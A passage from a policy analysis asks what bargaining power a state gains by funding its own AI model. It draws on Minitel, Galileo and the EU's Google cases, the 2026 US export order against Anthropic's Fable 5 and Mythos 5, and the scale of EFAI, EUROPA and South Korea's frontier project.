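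Continued support for Cyclades might not have given France much more influence. The Americans had more money and more universities working on networks. Krim notes that the web and the free operating system Linux both began in Europe, but the organizations in charge of them moved to the United States.

### Control at home and influence abroad

In France, Minitel's providers depended on the state. But to influence how the technology developed abroad, the state needed foreign engineers and companies to choose French designs, and it could not force them to.

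Some features that gave France control over Minitel at home probably made it harder to export. The kiosk needed a telephone company that would carry all the traffic and collect everyone's payments. The United States had just broken up its telephone monopoly, so no single American company could have offered this nationwide. Providers in other countries also had little reason to accept a French administration's rules if they could build their own systems.

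France Télécom's domestic control did not last once a foreign technology, the web, gave French companies another way to reach their customers. They could then leave Minitel, and France Télécom's rules mattered less each year.

A state that launches an AI model today would start with less control than France Télécom had in 1983, because people can already use foreign models over the Internet. To gain similar power, it would have to run something that companies could not easily avoid, such as the system through which public hospitals buy software. It could then require privacy protections or safety tests from any company that wanted to sell to those hospitals. But a foreign developer could meet those requirements with a special version for hospitals and leave its other models unchanged.

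## What bargaining power a state gains from its own model

France controlled Minitel's service providers because it ran their network, but a government that owns an AI model doesn't automatically control anything foreign developers need. The model can still give the government leverage in four ways, which require very different levels of model quality.

| Source of leverage | How it works | How good the state's model must be |
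|---|---|---|
| A fallback | Ministries and companies can switch to it if a foreign supplier cuts them off | Good enough for the task, and better than the other models they could still use |
| A bargaining chip | A foreign government or company offers something to influence what the state does with its model | It may still be under construction, but the other side must expect the state to finish it and must care about the result |
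| Technical knowledge | Staff who have trained a model help regulators check what developers tell them | Recent enough to have abilities and faults like those of the models under regulation, so probably no more than a year behind |
| Influence over standards | Developers elsewhere adopt the state's formats, tests or rules | Good enough that many outsiders choose to build on it |

### What a fallback is worth

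A fallback can improve a deal even if nobody ever cuts off access. Suppose a foreign model is worth €100 million a year to a country's hospitals, and serving them costs the developer €20 million. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the price is

p = (V − F + C) / 2

*V* is what the foreign model is worth to the hospitals, *F* is what their best alternative is worth, and *C* is the developer's cost. With no alternative, the hospitals pay €60 million. With a free open-weight model worth €50 million, they pay €35 million. A state model worth €40 million wouldn't change that price, because the hospitals already have something better. A state model worth €60 million would lower the price to €30 million. The government could instead keep paying €35 million and ask for something worth €5 million in return, such as the right to test each new version.

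A state therefore pays for the whole model but gains leverage only from what it adds to the models people can already download, which may be nothing. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones, and the best open-weight model in October 2026 came from a Chinese company.

A ministry might still refuse to use a free Chinese model, even on its own computers, because it fears the developer trained the model to leave security holes in the code it writes. The free model is worth nothing to that ministry, and a state model worth €40 million would bring the price down from €60 million to €40 million.

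The value of a fallback also depends on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures. In one, training becomes much cheaper and more companies catch up with the leaders, so buyers could easily find another supplier without the state's help. In another, each generation of models needs more computing power, data and money than the last. A state would then need its own model most, but would also have the most trouble paying for it.

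### Galileo and GPS

In 2004 the European Union negotiated with the United States over Galileo, a satellite navigation system that had not yet launched any satellites. The American military ran the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments wanted a system under civilian control that no foreign power could degrade or switch off. In March 2002 the US State Department announced that it saw no compelling need for Galileo. Later that month, European transport ministers released the money to develop it.

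The Pentagon objected mainly to Galileo's choice of radio frequencies. Galileo's planners intended to put an encrypted signal for governments on frequencies that overlapped with a new GPS military signal. In a war, American forces might want to jam Galileo to stop an enemy from using it, but doing so would also have jammed their own signal. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, had raised the problem with NATO's defense ministers in December 2001.

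The two sides signed an agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The Europeans changed the design of the encrypted signal so that the Americans could jam it separately. Both sides agreed to broadcast a common civilian signal, which would let one receiver use both systems, and to avoid trade rules that favored their own equipment. Galileo's first test satellite went up eighteen months later, and its first services began only in December 2016.

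Who gained more is debatable. The Europeans gave up the signal design they preferred, while the Americans accepted a rival they had called unnecessary and agreed to change the civilian signal on future GPS satellites. But an unfinished project got the European Union into the talks, where it influenced a technical standard.

Galileo had this effect because the Europeans had committed money, held rights to the frequencies and could interfere with an American weapon system. An AI model doesn't interfere with anyone else's model, so an American developer can ignore a weak European one. The closest equivalent to Galileo's leverage is a state's freedom to publish its model's weights. Washington might offer better access to American models in return for a promise to keep a dangerous model's weights secret. The model would have to be near the frontier, since criminals can already download weaker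 ones. The state would also be benefiting from a threat to act carelessly.

Galileo's promise also stayed credible longer than an AI laboratory's could. Navigation satellites last more than a decade, and a signal that was useful in 2004 is still useful now. A state that announced a frontier model and then fell two years behind would have little left to bargain with.

Galileo is a better fallback than any state AI model is likely to be. It is about as accurate as GPS, and most new phones receive signals from both, so their owners wouldn't have to switch anything if GPS became unavailable.

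### The European Commission's cases against Google

After Quaero, no European company came close to challenging Google in general web search, and Google handled more than 90% of searches in most European countries. The European Commission still forced Google to change some of its practices.

The Commission opened its investigation in November 2010. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service in search results. A year later it added €4.34 billion for the conditions Google imposed on makers of Android phones, and in March 2019 another €1.49 billion for restricting rival search advertisers. A court later reduced the Android fine to about €4.1 billion and annulled the advertising one.

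In response, Google let rival price-comparison services bid for places at the top of its results, licensed its apps separately to phone makers in Europe, and showed European owners of new Android phones a choice of search engines. These changes barely affected its share of searches.

The Commission's power came from European customers and from a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Google could have escaped only by giving up one of its largest markets. The Commission also got the technical knowledge it needed without running a search engine. In the price-comparison case, its staff analyzed about 1.7 billion search queries obtained from Google. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, whether or not a European model exists.

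Regulation of this kind is slow. The price-comparison case took almost seven years to reach a decision, and developers could release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. Such regulation can also provoke a foreign government. When the Commission fined Google another €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs.

A market also gives a regulator more power over how a company sells than over whether it sells. Google wanted to stay in Europe, so the Commission could punish it for treating European competitors unfairly. A fine is much less useful when a company wants to sell but its own government forbids it to, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

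### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic had just released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

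Anthropic turned off both models for all customers that day, Americans included, to be sure it complied with the order. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known U.S. use of export controls against a specific frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software could lose service even if all their staff were American.

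The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the safeguard bypass that apparently worried officials. The demonstration exposed a few minor software flaws that experts already knew about, and Anthropic argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders could not check the government's evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set a clear and fair procedure for doing so.

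European politicians treated the shutdown as proof that Europe depended too much on the United States. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The European AI Forum, an industry group, called for an immediate summit on technological sovereignty. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

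The order was short-lived. By 27 June the US government had allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

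OpenAI's models stayed available to Europeans throughout, which limited the harm. But DW reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its newer model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. A second American supplier helps if the first has a technical fault or raises its prices, but it offers little protection if the American government restricts access.

### The EU's wait for Mythos

The EU had trouble getting Anthropic's strongest models both before and after the order. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected American partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers did. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted the same opportunity.

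ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September after five months of negotiations, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By September there was a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA could not yet use. AI Frontiers wrote in June that the EU already had access to Mythos, but the later reports suggest it had only been promised access.

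The American order lasted less than three weeks, so it explains only a small part of the wait. Meanwhile, OpenAI had given ENISA GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA therefore had another powerful model to test with, but it also came from an American company.

Britain did better on early access, at least with Fable 5. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. The British state doesn't own a frontier model either, but it has testers whose work a developer can use, which may be why Anthropic gave them early access. That relationship didn't protect British users when Washington issued its order, and they lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

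### What a European model would have changed

In June 2026, a European model six to twelve months behind would have matched the leading models of June to December 2025. That would often have been good enough for drafting letters, summarizing reports or writing ordinary software. But as AI Frontiers points out, Europeans could already use GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and open-weight models for this work. Their main loss was in cyberdefense. Mythos Preview appeared only in April 2026, so a European model that far behind would probably have lacked the hacking abilities that made ENISA want access to Mythos.

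A state needs its own fallback model mainly as insurance against a long cutoff. If the hospitals in the earlier example lose a model worth €100 million a year and fall back on a free one worth €50 million, a 19-day cutoff costs them about €2.6 million. A state model worth €60 million would reduce that loss by only about €0.5 million, and the cutoff might end before they had moved their software to it. In a year-long cutoff, the state model would save them €10 million.

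A European model would probably not have stopped Washington from issuing the order, which concerned Fable's safeguards and was not aimed at Europe. But one as capable as Fable 5 might have made the order harder to justify. When American officials decide on export controls, they can consider whether foreigners can get a comparable product elsewhere, because a control achieves little if one is available. A model a year behind would not have affected that decision.

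A weaker model would not have given Anthropic much reason to give ENISA access sooner either, because a threat to use an alternative is persuasive only if the alternative can do the job. European testers who could find faults that Anthropic's own staff had missed might have had more influence, and hiring them would cost far less than training a frontier model.

The Commission's response so far doesn't depend on owning a model. The Record reports that the Commission is preparing a plan that would set criteria for which European institutions, infrastructure operators and researchers get access to advanced models, and measures to take if a company or foreign government withdraws that access. The Commission will also look into buying access jointly for several countries. Joint buying could strengthen Europe's position against a company, which would risk losing a larger contract, but not necessarily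 against the US government.

### Whether to secure access or build

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, focuses on guaranteeing access to foreign frontier models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The group's senior advisers include the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, who announced the first three Google fines as competition commissioner. The experts say the strategy is not a consensus document.

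*Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), a Czech summary of an expert strategy for European AI, reports that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion over the first three years. That is more than twenty times the €35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations estimated for the computing in its "CERN for AI". The two figures cover different things, but the gap shows how much the cost depends on whether a government wants a capable laboratory or a rival to OpenAI. The experts also warn that a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst choice.

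Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that experts have proposed a trade called "compute for access". American and Chinese companies badly need places to build data centers quickly. A European country would offer land, electricity and fast permits, and in return the company would guarantee Europeans the same access to its models as customers in its home country, including to restricted releases like Mythos Preview. If the company broke the contract, it could lose its cheap electricity or, in an extreme case, its chips. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the experts want it to reach 15% by 2030.

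Some evidence suggests that companies would be interested. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through 2029. But a contract with Anthropic could not have kept Fable 5 running in Europe in June, because the American government could still have ordered Anthropic to break it. The host country's best response would have been to threaten the data center and hope the company persuaded Washington to relent. Carrying out that threat would make other companies hesitate to build there, much as the June order made Europeans hesitate to depend on American models.

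Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, rejects the whole approach. He warned in October that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, how people may use it and which versions stay available. ENISA's experience supports this, since Anthropic decided when the agency got Mythos 5 and that it would not yet get version 5.1.

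Mensch also makes an economic argument. European customers pay American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, and he expects AI to add to that bill. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, also wants Europe to keep more of the value that AI creates. Both would benefit from a policy of building in Europe, so their forecasts deserve some caution. Keeping more money in Europe is also a different aim from gaining leverage, because a translation model could be profitable without making the US government any less willing to restrict exports.

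European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the head of the legal software company Legora think Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. Nič reports the strategy's estimate that customers pay a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for a European one that follows closely behind, which gives their view some support. Customers who won't pay for a slightly older model in normal times may still want one in an emergency, but emergency demand can't keep a company in business.

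The European Commission says its AI experts recommended both building frontier models and improving access to foreign ones. AI Frontiers gives the same advice, but says that building them looks unlikely in the near term. It notes that Meta still trails OpenAI and Anthropic despite plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defense budget.

A government with a limited budget could deliberately aim lower. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, suggests smaller, more efficient models that need less computing power. A modest laboratory that adapted open-weight models for hospitals and ministries would provide a fallback for everyday work and train people who could advise regulators. The strategy's warning about half-hearted attempts applies less to such a laboratory, because it would not be trying to reach the frontier. The laboratory would offer little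 protection against the most advanced cyberattacks, so the state would still need access to foreign models for that.

The choice therefore depends largely on how long a cutoff might last. If Washington will never interrupt access for more than a few weeks, contracts and cheap fallbacks are enough. Someone who expects the United States to withhold its best models from Europeans for years has a much stronger reason to accept Mensch's argument and the spending it requires.

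### Foreign chips

A state that trained its own model on American-designed chips would still be exposed to American export controls. The Biden administration planned to limit chip sales abroad under a rule that gave western European countries better terms than much of eastern Europe. President Trump withdrew the rule but has since used the threat of conditions on chip exports to get the EU to weaken its digital regulation, according to ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*.

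A chip ban would work more slowly than the Fable 5 order did. Chips already in a European data center would keep running, and so would a model whose weights the state held. But the model would soon fall behind. If the leaders' training runs continue to grow fivefold a year, a laboratory that starts with half their computing power and can't buy more will have a tenth as much as they do after one year and a fiftieth after two.

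If a state ran its own model in data centers rented from an American company, the US government might still be able to shut it down almost as quickly as it shut down Fable 5. Nolan reports that the EU gets 70% of its cloud computing from foreign companies.

Europe has one strong position in the chip industry because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Stanciuc reports that the strategy's experts want a group of willing European countries to use this position as leverage. ASML's existing monopoly gives Europe more influence over chipmaking than any likely European AI model would give it over AI.

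Europe would find it hard in practice to use ASML's chipmaking machines as leverage. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on export licenses for them, and ASML makes some of their most important parts in the United States. Refusing to sell the machines would also hurt the Taiwanese factories that produce the chips Europe wants to buy. The Centre for Future Generations considers both ASML and the size of the European market limited sources of leverage for such geopolitical reasons. Both may be more useful for discouraging a long cutoff than for settling a short dispute, since neither side would want to start a fight that damaged the whole industry.

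Countries could share the burden of using these levers by acting together. AI Frontiers notes that the chip supply chain also runs through Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that Britain has much of the world's expertise in testing AI. A threat from several of these countries together would be more credible than one from the Netherlands alone. But some of them rely on American military protection, which Washington could bring into the negotiations.

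### Whether owning a model weakens the will to regulate

Domestic AI companies have already made some European governments more reluctant to regulate. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Two young developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The final law kept binding duties but relaxed some of them for open models.

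Neither company belonged to the state. Public ownership would probably make regulators even more reluctant, as it seems to with American power plants. A government might also make its most important decisions about its own model without passing laws. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) argues that the EU increasingly steers AI through funding and partnerships with companies, which are harder for outsiders to examine than legislation.

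Pressure from domestic industry continues. In October 2026, 59 European leaders from science and business published an open letter, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), asking for more investment in AI. The first of their five priorities was "Simplification over Suffocation".

Dependence on foreign models can weaken regulation too. ECFR describes threats over chips, and the economist Cristina Caffarra accuses the Commission of giving in to American pressure and diluting its plan to favor European cloud suppliers. A decent domestic model might help officials enforce the AI Act against an American developer without worrying that hospitals would be left without a model, but it would not help them resist a threat of tariffs on cars.

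The Google cases suggest that a regulator without a champion can be fairly tough. Not having one also made the Commission's motives easier to defend. President Obama suggested in 2015 that European action against American technology companies was partly commercial, and the accusation would have been more convincing if the Commission had run its own search engine. A state with its own AI model would face the same suspicion whenever it restricted a foreign one, even for good safety reasons.

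The state may also lose some influence over other countries' rules for the same reason. ECFR proposes that Europeans give AI developers access to their data or factories only if the developers sign the EU's code of practice. It hopes that countries without frontier developers would then adopt similar rules. Those countries might be less willing to copy European rules if they thought the rules protected a European product. They would have good reason to check whether the state's own laboratory had signed the code and whether it had ever been punished for a violation.

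## How the cases apply to the public model efforts of 2026

Two public efforts in Europe and one in South Korea aim to build AI at or near the frontier. Britain and Switzerland have more modest projects.

The newest effort is EFAI, a laboratory that seven European states launched on 2 December 2026. Its founders want it to do research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised it €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. Telecompaper reports that the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

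The states will contribute more than the private partners if an hour on one of these chips is worth more than €1.60. Cloud companies generally charged more than that for Nvidia's H100 chip in 2025, so the states are probably EFAI's main funders.

The European Commission also ran the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a single open model. In June 2026 it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to its announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The model must have more than 400 billion parameters, mostly weights that training adjusts, and work in all 24 official EU languages. The prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputer network, for one year.

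South Korea is spending the most. Its government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a frontier project, and participating companies must match the money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government will take shares, possibly in a joint company formed by the country's top AI developers, so that the public can benefit from any profit.

Britain created a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research. In the same year, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus.

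| Effort | Who owns or runs it | Money and computing | Aim | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | A non-profit laboratory with public and private backers | More than €1 billion for the first phase; 100 million GPU-hours a year | New kinds of AI | Work starts in spring 2027 |
| EUROPA | A private consortium | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC for a year | An open model in 24 languages | Chosen in June 2026 |
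| South Korea's frontier project | Perhaps a joint company, partly state-owned | 4.7 trillion won plus private money; 10,000 GPUs | A rival to the best Chinese open models | Starts in March 2027 |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | The government | Up to £500 million | Stronger British AI companies | Created in 2025 |
| Apertus | Public universities and a supercomputing center | A public supercomputer | A fully documented public model | Released in 2025 |

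### How large the efforts are

100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year. If those chips are as fast as H100s, EFAI will have less than a thousandth of the computing power in use worldwide at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million of these, roughly 150 times as much as EFAI will have. Even if only a quarter of OpenAI's computing power were available for research, that would be nearly 40 times as much as EFAI's total.

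South Korea plans to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are two generations newer than the H100. Even if each were as fast as ten H100s, they would provide about 6% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The government has set aside 3.9 trillion won for them, or about $290,000 per chip, which presumably also covers servers and networking.

By the time South Korea's chips are running, the leading companies will have far more computing power than they do now. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. If it tripled again in 2026, South Korea's chips would provide about 2% as much computing power as OpenAI's. SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 GPUs in 2026, 66 times South Korea's order, according to Morales's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000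 AI GPUs this year* (2026).

The next table estimates the largest model each effort could train in a year, assuming that an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used between about 10% and 23% of their research computing for final training runs, and the last column applies that range.

| Effort | Computing assumed | Operations if one run uses the whole year | Operations if the final run uses 10–23% |
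|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | 11,400 H100s | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4–3.3 × 10^25 |
| South Korea | 10,000 chips, each equal to ten H100s | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3–2.9 × 10^26 |
| EUROPA | 2,500 H100s | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2–7.3 × 10^24 |

The figure for EUROPA is based on the assumption that EuroHPC has 100,000 chips as fast as an H100. EUROPA could use more than 23% of its allocation on the final run, because the prize is for training one model.

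On these assumptions, EFAI's largest model would probably exceed 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for heavier duties, but not 10^26, California's threshold for a frontier model. South Korea's largest model could exceed both, but it would still use less computing power than xAI used for Grok 4, released in 2025.

Apertus is smaller still. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion word fragments. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment, so this version would have taken roughly 6 × 10^24 operations.

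The gap between EUROPA's 400 billion parameters and Apertus's 70 billion is a poor guide to the cost of training or the quality of the result. The Commission encouraged a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each word. A model with 400 billion parameters that used 40 billion at a time would need less computing per word than Apertus.

The funding gap is similar. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). That is about 30 times what the South Korean government plans to invest and nearly 100 times EFAI's first billion euros.

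### Why catching up is harder now

CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, a leading model would cost about 150 times as much in EFAI's fifth year as in its first, but the states have promised the same number of GPU-hours each year. Faster chips would make up only part of the difference. CFG had expected EFAI to launch in the first quarter of 2026, and the delay was long enough for the cost of a leading model to more than double.

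Even the leading AI companies find these costs hard to predict. OpenAI gave investors a computing target of $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The $256 billion increase is more than 200 times EFAI's initial funding.

Government plans also go out of date sooner now. The Fifth Generation project began with a ten-year plan, and after about four years its researchers could see parts of it failing. South Korea's existing AI program started in 2025, aiming for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged within about a year that the competition had changed dramatically. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy center at Gachon University,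 wants the government to define its new goal more clearly because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

Skilled staff are harder to keep than they were in Japan in the 1980s, when researchers seldom changed employers. EFAI's private money is €160 million a year, which would pay 320 people €500,000 each and leave nothing for other expenses. A leading company can offer researchers higher pay and far more computing power for their experiments. South Korea may have less trouble, because its project could borrow staff from participating companies, as ICOT did.

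The older programs also depended less on foreign hardware. Japanese companies built ICOT's machines, and French companies made Minitel's terminals. South Korea is buying its chips from Nvidia, and the American company AMD is a founding partner of EFAI. Domyn (2026) says it is building a supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026), the EU has invited bids for up to seven of these large AI data centers, but they will also use American chips.

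South Korea has some protection because its companies make much of the fast memory that Nvidia's chips need. The European efforts have no comparable product, though Europe as a whole has ASML.

All this strengthens the economic lesson of the older programs. A public model will probably sell badly against the leading models, and any bargaining power that depends on its quality won't last without much more money.

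### Where the old cases are a poor guide

A state AI project is much less likely than the Fifth Generation to end without a usable product. ICOT had to create its own machines, languages and applications, whereas a government can now download and adapt an open-weight model only months behind the closed ones.

Everyone else can download the same model, though, so copying it brings no bargaining power. The South Korean project is also a doubtful investment because it aims to compete with Chinese developers that give their best models away. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so South Korea could match the Chinese models and still make little money.

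The Fifth Generation is also a weaker guide to racing than it first appears, because foreign governments reacted to it years before anyone could test its largest machines. Outsiders can test an AI model within days of its release, so companies should soon discover whether a state laboratory threatens them. One more laboratory also adds little pressure, because the leading companies are already racing one another. At the Paris summit where EFAI launched, eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, joined forces to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

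Governments may still copy one another, as Britain copied Japan. They can announce a project for reasons of security or prestige without checking how good the foreign model is.

A public AI model could help someone commit a serious crime even if it trails the leading models, a risk that none of the old cases involved. A public model released in late 2028 and one year behind the leaders would match the leading models of late 2027. Those will probably be better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. EUROPA's developers have to publish their model's weights, so they could not withdraw it later.

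### Whether EFAI repeats the Fifth Generation's bet

EFAI's founders describe their plans under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". This sounds like MITI's decision to move beyond ordinary computers, but EFAI is pursuing a wider range of approaches. Its early priorities include reinforcement learning, agentic AI, physical AI and world models, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding good results, and agentic AI carries out long tasks on its own. Physical AI controls robots and other machines. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, such as that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

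EFAI also doesn't need special hardware for each approach, whereas ICOT needed it for logic programming. Researchers can work on all four of EFAI's priorities using the same GPUs and move computing time from one to another if an idea fails.

But dividing 11,400 chips equally among four priorities would leave fewer than 3,000 for each. Leading companies already use reinforcement learning and build agents with many times that number. EFAI might do better to concentrate on world models or another approach that the companies neglect, although that would bring it closer to repeating ICOT's mistake.

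Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, has tried to avoid this choice. In its Next Frontier AI Challenge, ten teams from across Europe each pursue a different approach. Each team had to propose a way to improve an important measure, such as energy use or data needs, at least tenfold, according to Next Frontier AI. SPRIND will cut the field to at most three teams within two years and help each remaining team raise up to €1 billion, according to SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*. A team can receive up to €25 million before then.

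SPRIND argues that European teams would lose on cost and speed if they tried to copy today's leading laboratories, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. This is a good reason to look for new methods, but it is less helpful to a ministry that needs a working model next year.

EUROPA resembles the Fifth Generation more closely in that the Commission has fixed the model's size in advance, much as MITI committed itself to a 1,000-processor machine. Domyn had already developed models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to Heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model*, so it can probably meet the target. But if a smaller model worked better, Domyn would have to choose between building the better model and meeting the terms of the prize.

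EFAI might produce a breakthrough, such as a method that cuts the computation needed for training tenfold. Its 11,400 chips would then do the work of 114,000, still a fifteenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Because EFAI has promised to practice open science, OpenAI could use the method too, as American engineers used the datagram from Cyclades. Such a breakthrough is the most likely way for EFAI to speed up AI development elsewhere.

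### Whether EFAI will split like Quaero

Quaero's French and German companies wanted to build different things, and each government could fund its own side. EFAI's founders plan one laboratory with its own staff. They also intend to set up an EDIC, a type of legal body the EU created for joint digital projects by at least three countries. The EDIC still needs approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up.

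Having seven members should make EFAI less fragile than a two-country project. Airbus survived Britain's departure in its early years, and if all seven EFAI members contributed equally, losing one would leave 86% of the computing time. But they are unlikely to contribute equally, and losing France or Germany would do far more damage than losing Luxembourg.

With more members, it is also more likely that one will leave. If each had a 5% chance of leaving by the end of 2028, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would leave. Finland, France and Poland are due to hold national elections in 2027, and a new government might want to give the computing time to its own researchers. The states will provide that time on public machines, so a member that loses interest could give EFAI less of it without formally leaving.

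The members also have their own AI projects and companies to protect, such as SPRIND's competition in Germany, Domyn in Italy and Mistral in France. If each country insisted on a fair share of the jobs and grants, EFAI could become a way of distributing research money, as Ezratty concluded Quaero was. CFG recommends mixing nationalities within research teams, as CERN does, and avoiding decisions by consensus. It would be a good sign if EFAI's director could move computing time from a German team to a Finnish one without asking either government.

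### South Korea's competition

South Korea's original program was less exposed to both problems than EFAI is. One government paid for it, so no partner country could leave, and companies faced the kind of competition that Alvarez and colleagues found favors success. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the competition, and the government plans to choose two finalists in February 2027.

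However, the South Korean teams compete mainly to build the best general model for the same purpose. This tests which company is better but may not reveal whether they are all using the wrong approach. SPRIND's competition is better designed to reveal that.

The competition also spread computing power thinly. The government planned to give each finalist 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. When it asked the companies what they would need to compete at the frontier, they favored pooling resources. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the competition had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated".

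The new frontier project therefore gives up part of the original design. If the companies form a joint venture, the project will look more like ICOT. But South Korea's companies must invest their own money, so they have a stronger reason than the companies in ICOT did to leave or demand changes if the project goes badly.

The government is keeping the original competition alongside the frontier project and wants the competition's models to focus on particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts this will work, because companies and public agencies would probably prefer the frontier model if it succeeded. The two finalists may also join the frontier project instead, which would leave little of the competition.

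### What to expect by the end of 2028

The efforts' small scale is good evidence about racing and bargaining power, but weaker evidence about how carefully a public laboratory will work. The only safety-related entry condition in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge was full compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). South Korea had not announced its project's full terms by early October, and a single clause requiring outside tests could make a real difference.

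EFAI could help most by doing safety research. CFG wants it to focus on making AI reliable and easier to understand, and much of that work doesn't need the largest models. An earlier EU competition divided 8 million GPU-hours among four start-ups, according to LUMI, a European supercomputing project. EFAI could use more GPU-hours than that on safety research every year with less than a tenth of its allocation.

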